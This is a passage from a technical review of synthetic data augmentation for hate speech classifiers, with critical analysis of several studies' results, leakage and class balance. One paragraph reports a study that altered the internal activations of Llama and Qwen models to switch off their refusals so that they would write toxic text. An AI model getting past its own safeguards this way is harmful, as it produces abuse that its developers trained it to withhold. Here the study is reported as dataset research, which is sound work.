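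The gains are least convincing on unfamiliar data, where the classifiers were trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, improved from an F1 of 29.0 to 62.0 on SemEval, but flagging every post would have given an F1 of 57. ALBERT's recall rose from 17.9% to 93.2%, but its precision fell to 46.5%, so it flagged about 72% of the harmless posts.

Wullach and colleagues found that many of the words most typical of hate in the enlarged datasets, such as "barbarians" and "deranged", were absent from the real posts. They concluded that the method helps mainly by adding vocabulary and noted that models still struggle with sarcasm and implicit hate. This difficulty is to be expected, because the filter keeps only familiar kinds of hate.

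### Why simple edits can do worse than nothing

*Text Generation for Dataset Augmentation in Security Classification Tasks* (Welsh and Edwards, 2023) compared generated text with simple edits on OLID, a dataset of 14,200 tweets of which about 35% are offensive. Welsh and Edwards removed between 60% and 99% of the offensive tweets from the training data and replaced them with synthetic ones. The generator was Curie, a version of GPT-3 that they fine-tuned on the remaining tweets. The classifier was based on BERT.

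At each level of removal, they measured how far every method fell short of the best one. The average gaps were:

| Training data | Average gap to the best F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 texts, for three ways of fine-tuning | 0.7%, 1.5% and 1.9% |
| No augmentation, both classes cut equally | 2.5% |
| No augmentation, only offensive tweets cut | 3.9% |
| Words inserted by BERT | 12.5% |
| Synonym replacement | 13.8% |
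| Random word insertion | 14.2% |

The 0.7% figure is the distance from the best method, not a gain. Compared with not replacing the removed tweets, adding GPT-3's texts improved results by about three points on average, mostly because of the most extreme cuts. When at least 25% of the offensive tweets remained, generated text made almost no difference. Welsh and Edwards say generation helps most with 274 to 916 offensive tweets, but those numbers are 3% and 10% of the harmless tweets. The same percentages of the offensive tweets would be about 150 to 500.

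The poor results for simple edits seem to conflict with studies in which EDA or inserted punctuation helped. One reason is that when Welsh and Edwards kept only 1% of the offensive tweets, they needed 99 edited versions of each, which BERT could easily memorise. They suggest that expanding 3% of the data to 12% might work better than expanding it to 100%. A newer experiment with four datasets, described below, needed only about one synthetic post for each remaining toxic post, and EDA improved average macro-F1 by 1.2 points.

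The edits themselves probably did damage too. Stretching can't be the whole explanation, because the edits did worse than no augmentation at almost every level of removal, and with 40% of the tweets left, each needed only one or two new versions. Two of the three methods insert words, which may not fit the tweet, and Juuti and colleagues also found that BERT did best when a thesaurus changed as little as possible.

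The results also depend on the classifier. When Welsh and Edwards repeated the experiment on fake hotel reviews, using a network without a pre-trained language model, simple edits beat no augmentation, with average gaps of 9% to 11% compared with 14%. Simple edits can therefore do better in a study that uses a weaker classifier, makes few copies or edits lightly. None of these experiments included exact copies, so we can't tell from them how much of GPT-3's advantage came from what it wrote.

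### A generator rewarded for toxicity

Two recent methods change how the generator learns. Bodaghi, Fung and Schmitt (2025), in *AugmenToxic*, who work at McGill and Concordia universities in Montreal, use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a score for its output. Their method has four stages:

1. They fine-tune FLAN-T5, a language model with 250 million parameters, to paraphrase ordinary sentences.
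2. The model paraphrases more sentences, and Perspective API scores the results for toxicity. A score of at least 0.7 earns a reward of 1, and a lower score costs 10.
3. A penalty keeps the model from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well. If p is the probability that the model now gives to its output and q is the probability that the model from stage 1 would have given it, the total reward is

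   toxicity reward − β × log(p / q),

   where β sets the strength of the penalty.
4. The finished model paraphrases each toxic comment in the training data nine times. The researchers keep the versions that score at least 0.3 on Perspective.

The starting data contained 16,225 toxic Wikipedia comments and 143,346 others. Of 146,025 paraphrases, 122,951 (84%) passed the cut-off, compared with 109,699 (75%) without reinforcement learning and only 29,583 (20%) with back-translation. Reinforcement learning added much less to the yield than the ordinary fine-tuning before it. Perspective also supplied the reward and, at a much lower cut-off, the final count. If Perspective wrongly scores a comment as toxic because it names a group, the method rewards the generator for writing more comments like it.

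The paraphrases may also be very close to the originals. Their word overlap with human reference paraphrases rose from 0.42 to 0.80 during reinforcement learning, which the researchers interpret as better paraphrasing. But the reward was unrelated to paraphrase quality, and the references reuse most of the words in the source sentences, so a model that had learned to change very little would score just as high.

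Bodaghi and colleagues compared their balanced dataset with cost-sensitive learning, here a weighted loss on the original comments. BERT's scores were:

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments, weighted loss | 75.8 | 89.8 | 82.2 |
| Balanced with back-translation | 95.6 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| Balanced with paraphrases, no reinforcement learning | 96.1 | 97.3 | 96.7 |
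| Balanced with the full method | 96.9 | 97.7 | 97.3 |

The 15-point gain over the weighted loss comes mostly from differences between the test sets. The researchers split each dataset separately, so they tested the weighted-loss classifier on real comments, 10% of them toxic, and the others on a mix that was half toxic. The weighted-loss classifier's precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 3.3%, nearly the same as the full method's 3.1%. On a half-toxic test set, the weighted-loss classifier would have a precision of 96.5% and an F1 of about 93.

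The remaining difference is in recall, and leakage could easily account for it. In the full method's dataset, 88% of the toxic texts are generated, and nearly every toxic text in the test set has another version of the same comment in the training set. Across the five balanced datasets built from the Wikipedia comments, BERT's F1 rises with dataset size, as it would with leakage. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method beats a weighted loss. Testing both classifiers on the same real comments would be a simple way to find out whether it does. Anyone who wants to rebuild the generator will need a new scorer, because Perspective API is closing.

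### A generator that avoids neutral text

Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026), in *ToxiGAN*, don't use large language models to process or generate toxic text. They use a generative adversarial network, in which generators are trained to produce texts that a separate network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones.

Each toxic class has its own small generator, which first learns from the real posts of that class. A language model, Llama 3.2, writes only neutral posts, using real neutral posts as examples. The discriminator sorts texts into the toxic classes, a neutral class and a class for fakes. Training then alternates between two goals:

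- **Toxicity:** the generator lowers the cosine similarity between its text and the most similar neutral post.
- **Authenticity:** the generator raises the probability that the discriminator assigns its text to the right toxic class.

The researchers alternate between the two losses because they change at different rates, so one could dominate in a fixed mixture. Both goals are necessary because a meaningless string of words is also unlike a neutral post, and only the authenticity step discourages it.

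They tested the method on tweets, chats from the gaming platform Discord, posts from Twitter and Gab, and Reddit comments. They kept half of the labelled training data and replaced the rest with synthetic examples. The scores below are averages over the four datasets and five runs:

| Replacement for the missing posts | BERT, hate F1 | BERT, macro-F1 | RoBERTa, hate F1 | RoBERTa, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
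| None | 44.0 | 53.2 | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Copies | 44.6 | 53.6 | 46.6 | 55.6 |
| EDA | 45.4 | 54.4 | 47.0 | 56.4 |
| Back-translation | 45.6 | 54.7 | 47.2 | 56.3 |
| Mistral, shown five examples | 45.5 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.7 | 52.6 | 45.6 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 43.9 | 53.2 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| ToxiGAN | 46.7 | 55.2 | 48.4 | 57.3 |
| The real posts | 46.4 | 54.8 | 48.8 | 57.6 |

This comparison is much better than most because it includes copies and real posts and uses the same test data throughout. ToxiGAN beats copying by about two points of hate F1, and it beats the next-best method by 1.1 points with BERT and 0.5 with RoBERTa. The smaller of these leads could be noise, because the main results come without standard deviations. Without the neutral posts and the toxicity step, BERT's hate F1 fell to 44.3, slightly below the score for copying, so the adversarial network alone gave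 no improvement.

Li and colleagues suggest that guided synthetic text can be as effective as real posts, but their results on the tweets are a reason for caution. With BERT, every method except copying scored higher than adding real posts, and back-translation led by 3.7 points of hate F1. Real posts from the same source should be about the best addition possible, so something other than text quality must be affecting these scores. The researchers did not tune thresholds, and they left fairness tests for later work.

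### Patronising language and other toxic classes

The GPT-2 results did not carry over to a larger generator. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024), in *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, applied Wullach and colleagues' method to six datasets, using GPT-3 Curie. Four contain English hate speech, one contains toxic German comments, and one contains patronising and condescending language, such as pity for people in need. They generated at least 40,000 texts for each class in each dataset, for about $270 in total. For each dataset, they filtered the texts with the classifier that had done best on the real data, again using a threshold of 0.7.

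The table shows how many of the texts written for the toxic class passed, and macro-F1 for HateBERT, a BERT model trained further on hateful Reddit comments:

| Dataset | Toxic texts kept | Real data | Real data, balanced by deletion | All synthetic texts added | Balanced with synthetic texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta-2018 | 13% | 81.0 | 69.2 | 79.6 | 71.5 |
| Davidson-2017 | 4% | 92.6 | 87.8 | 84.2 | 89.6 |
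| Stormfront | 57% | 71.2 | 83.6 | 65.8 | 78.9 |
| HatEval | 55% | 43.4 | 49.0 | 43.2 | 46.9 |
| German comments | 13% | 38.7 | 79.0 | 60.2 | 65.7 |
| Patronising language | 23% | 71.5 | 64.7 | 72.3 | 73.7 |

Synthetic text beat both ways of using the real data on only one task, detecting patronising language. BERT's score on that task also rose, from 71.8 to 73.1, when synthetic texts balanced the classes. On the four hate speech datasets and the German comments, HateBERT always did better with some version of the real data alone.

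The apparent gains on Stormfront and the German comments come from unusual test sets, in which about half the texts are toxic, judging by the scores of classifiers that gave every text the same label. Anything that makes a classifier flag more texts will look good on such a test, and deleting harmless posts worked better than adding synthetic ones. The improvement on the patronising-language dataset is more meaningful because only about 10% of its test texts are positive. However, that improvement is only about two points and comes from single runs, without a tuned threshold or a control that added copies of existing texts.

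Filtering also upset the class balance. On Davidson-2017, it left 1,521 toxic texts and 41,790 harmless ones. Using them all adds about 27 harmless texts to the training set for every toxic one, which is the opposite of what a developer wants for a rare class. On Founta-2018, the ratio was almost eight to one.

Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz think that a harm filter in GPT-3 limited the hateful output and interfered less with patronising text. The survival rates don't fit this explanation well, because Stormfront had the highest rate, more than twice that of patronising language. Welsh and Edwards also got useful offensive tweets from the same model. Differences between the filtering classifiers may have mattered more, because a classifier trained on skewed data rarely gives the rare class a score above 0.7.

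Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz also suggest that their baselines were stronger than those of Wullach and colleagues, which would leave less room for improvement. But they compare their own macro-F1 with the earlier study's hate-class F1. On Founta-2018, Wullach and colleagues' BERT had a hate-class F1 of 68.8, which corresponds to a macro-F1 of about 83, compared with 82 for Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz's BERT.

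Mistakes in the data also make the negative results less certain. Spanish posts got into the HatEval generator's training data, and 75 of the 609 German test comments also appeared in the training set. The method appears not to have helped with hate speech here, for reasons that remain unclear.

### Refusals and softened hate

Newer commercial models are harder to use as generators because their developers train them not to write abuse. In a test for *PersonaHate* (2026), GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of direct requests for hateful text, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku refused all of them. Refusals are easy to filter out of the generated data, but the remaining texts may be a poor sample of the hate on a platform.

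The survey by Kath and colleagues warns that synthetic abuse reflects each generator's safety limits and has a skewed sentiment. It cites *Bias and Cyberbullying Detection and Data Generation Using Transformer Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which asked several chatbots for biased and bullying sentences in May 2024. Most were less likely to write bullying than biased text, and some refused requests that others readily fulfilled, which supports the warning about safety limits. The evidence on sentiment is weaker. Biased sentences from one model mostly scored as negative and neutral ones as positive, but this is to be expected and doesn't show that safety training skewed the sentiment.

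The effect on the rare class depends on which requests the generator refuses. Suppose half of real hateful posts are threats and half are polite insinuations, and the generator refuses 95% of requests for threats but 50% of requests for insinuations. A thousand requests for each then produce 50 threats and 500 insinuations, so threats make up 9% of the synthetic texts. If the developer adds as many synthetic texts as there are real hateful posts, the odds rule gives a factor of about 1.2 for threats and 2.8 for insinuations. Although the hateful class has doubled, the classifier becomes much more sensitive to insinuations but hardly more sensitive to threats. It also becomes more likely to flag harmless posts that resemble the insinuations.

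Some generators comply but write something milder than requested. Li and colleagues suspect this is why the GPT models did badly in their comparison, where many of the generated texts were fluent but neutral or diluted. On the posts from Twitter and Gab, GPT-4.1's texts lowered BERT's hate F1 from 34.6 to 26.0, and GPT-4o's lowered it to 29.3. Texts from Mistral, which has looser restrictions, raised it to 36.1 when the prompt included examples. The comparison used GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest version of that model, so limited ability may also have contributed.

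The same softening occurs when a model only has to describe existing abuse. *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025) uses model-written explanations of toxic comments and hateful memes as extra input for a classifier. Simple requests for these explanations often led to refusals or filtered answers. Even the explanations the model gave tended to avoid strong language, so the method collects the offensive words in a separate list to preserve them for the classifier.

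Switching off the refusals doesn't fully solve the problem. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) altered the internal activations of Llama 3 and Qwen models to stop refusals and had them write toxic versions of neutral sentences. The models did so but kept reusing a small set of insults. Detoxification systems, which rewrite toxic sentences politely, scored up to 30% lower when trained on these texts than when trained on human examples. Detoxification is a different task from classification, but a narrow vocabulary is a particular problem for augmentation, because the GPT-2 texts in Wullach and colleagues' experiments probably helped mainly by adding new words.

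## Detection of hate against rarely covered groups

Most experiments so far give one score for all hateful posts, which reveals little about any particular target group. If 3% of the hateful posts in a test set attack disabled people, a classifier that misses every one of them loses only three points of recall. The two BERT models that Röttger and colleagues tested had almost the same macro-F1 on their own test data (70.8 and 70.3), yet one misclassified most HateCheck cases about women and the other misclassified most cases about disabled people.

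### Scarce groups and difficult groups

*The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 492 datasets from papers published up to March 2022. It recorded which groups the datasets' creators named in their definition of hate or deliberately covered in their sampling and labels. Race appeared in 38% of the datasets, gender in 35%, religion in 32% and sexuality in 22%, while age, disability and social class were rare. In 36% of the datasets, the creators named no group.

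Scarcity is only part of the problem, because classifiers also struggle to detect hate against some well-covered groups. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight language models on ten target groups, and every model had its lowest AUC on hate against either women or black people. The ranking of groups also changes from one test to another. In *PersonaHate*, which tested Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 on texts written by language models, F1 was highest for religion (89.6) and lowest for sexuality (78.3). In the experiment described next, religion had the lowest score and sexuality the highest. Some of these differences may arise because F1 rises with the share of hateful posts in the test data, which can differ between groups.

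A test that changes only the name of the group avoids this problem. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) ran such a test on four language models, using hateful HateCheck templates. All four models agreed well with the correct labels overall, but changing the group reversed the classification of 10.5% of the templates for one model and 0.9% for another.

A low F1 for a group can also come from harmless texts being flagged, which adding hateful examples would not fix. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones. It is therefore better to measure recall and the false positive rate separately for each group, as *Lost in Moderation* (2025) does for commercial moderation services.

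### 1,000 real posts and 30,000 synthetic ones

Casula and Tonelli (2025), in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, tested whether augmentation helps with target groups that have few examples. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has 35,243 posts, 26% of them hateful. Annotators marked which of seven kinds of identity each post concerns, whether or not the post is hateful. The researchers drew 1,000 posts at random as their only gold data and repeated the experiment five times with different draws.

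Casula and Tonelli generated new posts with the standard pipeline from the previous section. They used Llama 3.1 8B, two smaller and older models called OPT and T5, and a version of each already trained to follow instructions. They tried each of these six models in two ways, either fine-tuning it on the 1,000 posts or showing it three examples. They also ran every version with and without naming a target group in the request, which made 24 setups. When they named groups, they asked for equally many posts about each of the seven.

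Each setup produced 50,000 supposedly hateful and 50,000 supposedly harmless posts. The researchers filtered these with a DeBERTa classifier and kept up to 15,000 per class. They then trained a new DeBERTa classifier on the real and synthetic posts. For comparison, they trained others on the 1,000 real posts alone, on those posts duplicated to a total of 31,000, and on the 1,000 posts plus 30,000 EDA versions. Casula and Tonelli's 2024 preprint also tests mixtures of 15,000 EDA versions and 15,000 generated posts.

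The hate-class F1 scores on real posts were:

| | No augmentation | Copies | EDA | Llama Instruct, no group named | Llama, group named | EDA and T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.652 | 0.653 | 0.714 | 0.709 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| Gender | 0.635 | 0.652 | 0.687 | 0.679 | 0.678 | 0.695 |
| Race | 0.696 | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.768 | 0.767 | 0.778 |
| Origin | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.578 | 0.596 |
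| Sexuality | 0.756 | 0.787 | 0.806 | 0.797 | 0.801 | 0.815 |
| Religion | 0.485 | 0.571 | 0.601 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.628 |
| Disability | 0.698 | 0.732 | 0.799 | 0.753 | 0.774 | 0.808 |
| Age | 0.545 | 0.555 | 0.589 | 0.591 | 0.620 | 0.588 |

(Both Llama columns use three examples in the prompt. Llama Instruct was the best generator overall. The last column comes from the preprint and uses a T5 model fine-tuned with group names.)

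EDA beat every generator overall and for every group except age. Without augmentation, detection scores were much higher for disability than for religion and origin, although disability is one of the less common topics in the corpus. Casula and Tonelli suggest that religion and origin are harder because they are so broad. For example, hate against Muslims and hate against Jews involve different accusations, so training a classifier on posts about one group may do little to help it detect hate against the other.

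The best score for age, 0.620, came from a generator that received the name of the group, but this is weak evidence that naming the group helps. The score is the highest of 24, its standard deviation between runs was 0.08, and its lead over EDA is smaller than the standard error of the difference. Two rows of the results, for the instruction-following version of OPT fine-tuned without group names and for T5 shown examples with group names, also have identical scores and standard deviations for all seven groups, although their overall scores differ. At least one row must be wrong, so neither is usable. Excluding both leaves ten comparisons of the same generator with and without group names. Naming the group improved the score for age in four of the ten and for religion in five.

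One reason may be that the generators often produced posts that were not about the requested group. Two annotators checked samples from each setup and found that only 36% to 72% of the posts were about that group. The figure was 53% for the Llama setup with the best score for age. In one example, a request for a post about age produced an insult aimed at white men.

The mixture of EDA and T5 had the highest overall score, but only six of the 16 mixtures beat EDA alone. The average for all 16 was 0.712, slightly below EDA's 0.714. Mixing in generated text may help with the right generator, but developers can't rely on it.

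### How much of the gain comes from new text?

Copying raised the score for every group, by between 1 and 9 points, so the group scores don't support attributing EDA's entire six-point overall gain to its new wording. Yet copying barely changed the overall score, which is hard to explain because nearly every post in the corpus concerns at least one of the seven groups.

The overall score of 0.653 reported for copying is probably a mistake. Copying averaged 0.658 over the seven groups, and six generator setups with similar averages, between 0.648 and 0.661, had overall scores between 0.682 and 0.691. EDA's real lead over copying is therefore likely to be about three points. Going by the group averages, copying achieved 56% of EDA's gain. It achieved 74% for religion but only 23% for age.

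The rest of EDA's lead may not come from new wording either. Copying all 1,000 posts equally leaves 26% of the training set hateful, whereas half of the EDA examples are hateful. By the odds rule, raising the share from 26% to half multiplies the odds that a post is hateful by about 2.8, so a threshold of 0.5 after balancing works like a threshold of 0.26 before it. For a classifier that can reach an F1 of about 0.7, the best threshold is around 0.35, which is closer to 0.26 than to 0.5. Balancing the classes could therefore raise F1 without any new text. Copying only the hateful posts until they made up half of the set would have tested this, but the study did not include that control.

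But class balance can't explain every gain. In two setups that named the group, only about 500 and 300 hateful texts passed the filter. If all 15,000 harmless texts passed, less than 5% of the training set was hateful, down from 26% originally. Overall F1 still rose to 0.683 and 0.684. Longer training may explain these gains. The classifier without augmentation processed 5,000 posts in five epochs, while one with 30,000 added texts processed 93,000 in three. In both setups, the average over the groups was nearly identical to the average with copying, which also lengthened training.

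Surprisingly, adding texts from T5 with three examples and no group named raised overall F1 to 0.700, even though the annotators judged none of the sampled texts realistic and could not assign labels to them. The average over the groups was 0.674, compared with 0.675 for the best generator overall, and the score for age, 0.596, was higher than EDA's. These texts had passed the filter, so they probably contained words that the filter associated with hate, and they also balanced the classes. OPT's texts were equally unrealistic and included the same number of hateful examples, but they gave no improvement.

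Generating convincing posts about a neglected group may therefore add little benefit beyond that of longer training and a changed class balance. Real information about the group could still matter, but this experiment can't separate its effect from the other two.

### The same classifiers on HateCheck

HateCheck gives a second view of the same groups, though it has no cases about age. The hate-class F1 scores were:

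| | No augmentation | EDA | Llama, group named | EDA and T5 | EDA and OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.142 | 0.400 | 0.286 | 0.305 | 0.458 |
| Trans people | 0.101 | 0.485 | 0.203 | 0.299 | 0.526 |
| Gay people | 0.252 | 0.590 | 0.371 | 0.470 | 0.646 |
| Black people | 0.216 | 0.643 | 0.433 | 0.472 | 0.671 |
| Disabled people | 0.113 | 0.463 | 0.232 | 0.323 | 0.533 |
| Muslims | 0.147 | 0.546 | 0.419 | 0.412 | 0.608 |
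| Immigrants | 0.109 | 0.420 | 0.287 | 0.318 | 0.529 |

(Both mixtures come from the preprint and use generators fine-tuned with group names.)

The gains are much larger on HateCheck than on the original corpus. Casula and Tonelli point out that HateCheck uses neutral group names in sentences such as "I hate immigrants", while hateful posts in the corpus often contain slurs. A classifier trained on 1,000 posts from the corpus finds very little of the hate in HateCheck. Assuming a precision of at least 69%, its F1 of 0.142 for hate against women corresponds to a recall of about 8%, and the F1 of 0.400 with EDA corresponds to 25% to 28%.

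The best mixture also differs between the two tests. EDA with T5 did best on the corpus, but on HateCheck it did worse than EDA alone for every group. EDA with OPT did best on HateCheck but had the lowest overall score of all 16 mixtures on the corpus. A developer who used only one of the tests could easily choose a method that does badly on the other.

EDA made the classifier fairer by one measure and less fair by another. Compared with no augmentation, the ratio of the best group's score to the worst group's fell from 2.5 to 1.6, but the absolute gap between the two scores grew from 0.15 to 0.24.

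None of these scores gives the false positive rate on harmless cases. More than two-thirds of HateCheck's cases are hateful, so flagging every case would yield a hate-class F1 of about 0.81, higher than any score in the table. With this mix, a classifier with 50% recall and a 5% false positive rate has the same F1, 0.66, as one with 60% recall and a 50% false positive rate. The HateCheck results also don't include copying, so it is unclear how much of EDA's gain comes from new wording.

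In *Learning from the Worst* (2020), researchers repeatedly collected posts designed to fool a classifier and retrained it on them. The second model correctly labelled 91% of the hateful HateCheck test cases but only 67% of the harmless ones, a lower share than the first model. Its hate-class F1 would be about 0.88, which looks excellent despite the errors on harmless cases. The fourth model got 95% of the hateful and 93% of the harmless cases right, so a classifier can do well on both.

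### Personas and 34 target groups

The *PersonaHate* project, from the CISPA research centre in Germany, addresses scarcity by asking language models for the same number of texts about each of 34 groups. To avoid repetitive phrasing, the researchers gave the models personas, which are short descriptions of a speaker's attitudes and manner. They started with about 457,000 personas, more than half of which GPT-4o had inferred from hateful posts on the forum 4chan. The rest came from a general collection.

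An algorithm then picked 2,285 personas that differed as much as possible. It started with a random one and repeatedly added the persona farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. Eight language models wrote positive and negative remarks about every group in the voice of each persona, which produced 791,283 usable texts. Six models voted on the labels, and a text counted as hateful if at least four agreed.

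Although the number of requests was the same for each group, only 3.5% of the texts about atheists were hateful, compared with 27% of those about Jews. The researchers therefore built a balanced training set of 67,452 texts, using up to 1,000 hateful texts per group and as many harmless ones. In a separate check of 400 texts, the majority of three human annotators agreed with the models' label 87% of the time.

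Personas seem to make the texts more varied. For GPT-4o-mini, the average cosine distance between texts was 0.58 with personas and 0.42 without. That comparison is doubtful because the model refused nearly all requests without a persona, and the few texts it wrote may be unusually similar. Stronger evidence is that personas that differed more led to texts that differed more (a correlation of 0.61).

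The researchers tested their classifiers on four outside benchmarks. Language models wrote the texts in HateBenchSet, while people wrote those in HateXplain, Davidson-2017 and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. F1 before and after further training on PersonaHate was:

| Classifier | HateBenchSet | HateXplain | Davidson-2017 | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 75.4 → 86.8 | 63.5 → 65.0 | 73.6 → 79.0 | 71.8 → 70.8 |
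| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 78.1 → 87.1 | 63.7 → 65.7 | 71.9 → 74.6 | 71.8 → 69.2 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4 → 87.8 | 72.4 → 69.2 | 82.3 → 81.3 | 66.7 → 70.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 → 87.1 | 71.7 → 74.1 | 90.8 → 84.6 | 68.8 → 70.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3 → 85.8 | 69.3 → 77.1 | 74.4 → 82.6 | 60.8 → 68.0 |

The first four classifiers had already learned to detect hate or toxicity from other data. They gained 8.3 points on average on HateBenchSet, but only about half a point on the three human-written benchmarks, where five of the twelve scores fell. Most of the benefit for an existing classifier is therefore in detecting machine-written hate. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 7 to 8 points on every benchmark, but it had no earlier training for this task. A DeBERTa classifier trained only on PersonaHate averaged 77.5, a high score for a model trained without any real hateful posts labelled for the task.

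There is less evidence on individual groups. The researchers give before-and-after scores for 12 of the 34 groups, using a very small language model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, and the machine-written texts of HateBenchSet. Average F1 was 28.1 without training, 55.6 after training on about 2,000 texts about the group, and 79.9 after training on the full set. The three scores were 9.8, 57.0 and 75.5 for physical disability, and 37.9, 71.3 and 86.6 for Muslims.

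The researchers conclude that examples about other groups improve detection for the groups where it is weakest. But the full set is more than 30 times larger, so size may explain much of the difference. When they held the size at 2,000 texts and used all eight generators, expanding coverage from one group to all 34 raised DeBERTa's average F1 on the four benchmarks from 70.8 to 72.6. They also report a 10.2-point gain from wider group coverage, but that figure matches the difference between a one-group set of 2,000 texts and a 34-group set of 10,000. With 10,000 texts about five groups, using eight generators instead of one added 4 points, so the variety of generators may matter at least as much as the number of groups.

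Age is not among the 34 groups because the researchers considered hate against age groups hard to define. They tested ageism separately, after generating 540 training texts about six newer topics of hate. The score for ageism rose from 42.5 to 61.5 for Cardiff-RoBERTa and from 49.8 to 68.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. These scores are probably averages over the hateful and harmless classes, because Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 34.7 for ageism with a reported recall of 3%, and at that recall its F1 for the hateful class alone could not exceed 6.

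The study gives no false positive rates for the trained classifiers, either overall or by group. The researchers also removed posts labelled "offensive" from the benchmarks that use that label, although offensive posts were the largest source of false flags in the Twitter audit. A classifier that learned to flag any rude remark about a group could therefore score well on these tests and still flag many posts that aren't hateful.

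## How augmentation can raise false positives on identity terms

Augmentation can help a classifier find more hate against Muslims but also make it flag more harmless posts about them. This can happen in three ways. Adding hateful examples raises their share of the training data, which lowers the effective threshold for every post. The synthetic hateful posts may also name a group more often than real ones do. Finally, a network trained repeatedly on the same few posts may come to rely on the group's name rather than the words around it. Raising the threshold undoes only the first effect.

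### One identity term in 10,000 posts

Take 700 hateful and 9,300 harmless posts, and suppose that the word "Muslim" occurs in 60 of the hateful posts and 40 of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio of the word is its frequency in hateful posts divided by its frequency in harmless ones:

(60 / 700) ÷ (40 / 9,300) ≈ 20.

The developer then enlarges the hateful class to 9,100 posts, either by using thirteen copies of each original or by adding 8,400 synthetic posts that mention Muslims twice as often as the real ones do.

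| | Hateful posts with the word | Harmless posts with the word | Hateful share of posts with the word | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 60 of 700 | 40 of 9,300 | 60% | 20 |
| Thirteen copies of each hateful post | 780 of 9,100 | 40 of 9,300 | 95% | 20 |
| Synthetic posts with twice as many mentions | 1,500 of 9,100 | 40 of 9,300 | 97% | 38 |

By the odds rule, copying multiplies the predicted odds of hate by 13 for every post, with or without the word. This raises the figure from 60% to 95%, although the word is no stronger a sign of hate than before. The default threshold of 0.5 now flags any post that would have scored above about 7% without copying.

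Harmless posts about Muslims are still affected most, because the word had already raised their scores. Suppose that 20 of the 40 harmless posts that mention Muslims scored between 7% and 50% before augmentation, compared with 463 of the other 9,260 harmless posts. The false positive rate then rises by 50 points for posts that mention Muslims and by 5 points for the rest. Raising the threshold to 93% would reverse both increases.

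No single threshold can reverse the effect of the extra mentions. If the synthetic posts otherwise resemble the real ones, the predicted odds that a post is toxic grow by a factor of 25 for posts with the word and about 12 for all others. Even at a threshold of 93%, the classifier would flag a harmless post about Muslims that scored 35% before augmentation, while it would flag a post without the word only if it had scored more than 52%.

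Synthetic text can also weaken the link. If the new posts had mentioned Muslims half as often as the real ones, the ratio would have fallen to about 11. The model-written paraphrases described earlier could have this effect, because more than a third of them no longer mentioned the original group. Adding synthetic harmless posts that name the group would also lower the ratio.

The table doesn't account for the effect of repetition, because the odds rule treats thirteen copies of a post like thirteen different posts, and a real network may not. Sixty hateful posts provide only sixty contexts for the word "Muslim", however often they are repeated. A network can fit them by memorising a few words from each or by treating "Muslim" itself as a sign of hate.

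### The class share and repetition in practice

A likelihood ratio of 20 is high. The counts for Civil Comments in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) imply a ratio of about 1.5, as 83.6% of the comments that mention an identity are non-toxic, compared with 92.1% of the others. The identities include men, women, white people and Christians, so the ratio for Muslims or gay people alone may well be higher.

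Even this weak link matters once a developer balances the classes. Balancing multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by about 7.8, which raises the toxic share from 16% to 61% among comments that mention an identity and from 8% to 40% among the rest. At a threshold of 0.5, a classifier that used only whether a comment mentions an identity would flag nothing before balancing and every comment that mentions one afterwards. Real classifiers use much more information, but their predictions could shift in the same way when the other words in a comment give little evidence of whether it is toxic.

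Some researchers attribute their gains to a shift of this kind. *PSK@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a system that detects toxic chat messages in the game World of Tanks. The developers had a language model paraphrase messages from the rare toxic classes, and got the best results when 1,921 paraphrases made up 5% of the training data. At 7% to 10%, the classifier overfitted to patterns in the synthetic text. The developers suggest that the paraphrases helped by making predictions more "aggressive" on the rare classes. If so, lowering the threshold for those classes might have produced similar gains.

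In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained BERT on Civil Comments. They split the comments into four groups, by toxicity and by whether they mentioned an identity, and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the classifier handled worst. When they balanced the classes by repeating toxic comments, this accuracy collapsed over a long training run and ended up no better than without balancing. Weighting the loss had the same effect, but deleting non-toxic comments to balance the classes did not cause a collapse.

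They blame overfitting to the smaller group within the toxic class, since the network sees each comment in that group most often. In Civil Comments, this group is the toxic comments that don't mention an identity, about 12,700 compared with 17,700 that do. A network that memorises these comments may fail to recognise new ones like them and depend more on identity terms in other comments.

But the result has another plausible explanation. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weighting fades as training continues, so the classifier may simply have gone back to missing toxic comments, as it would without balancing. Worst-group accuracy doesn't distinguish this from a rise in false positives. LaBonte and colleagues also trained for longer than usual, and well-timed early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse. Their best result on Civil Comments, a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%, came from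 deleting non-toxic comments until there were three for every toxic one, then oversampling the toxic ones.

### GPT-2 against plain copies

A better test of augmentation holds the class share constant and includes a control with copies. Casula and Tonelli (2023), in *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection*, did both. They used four English datasets:

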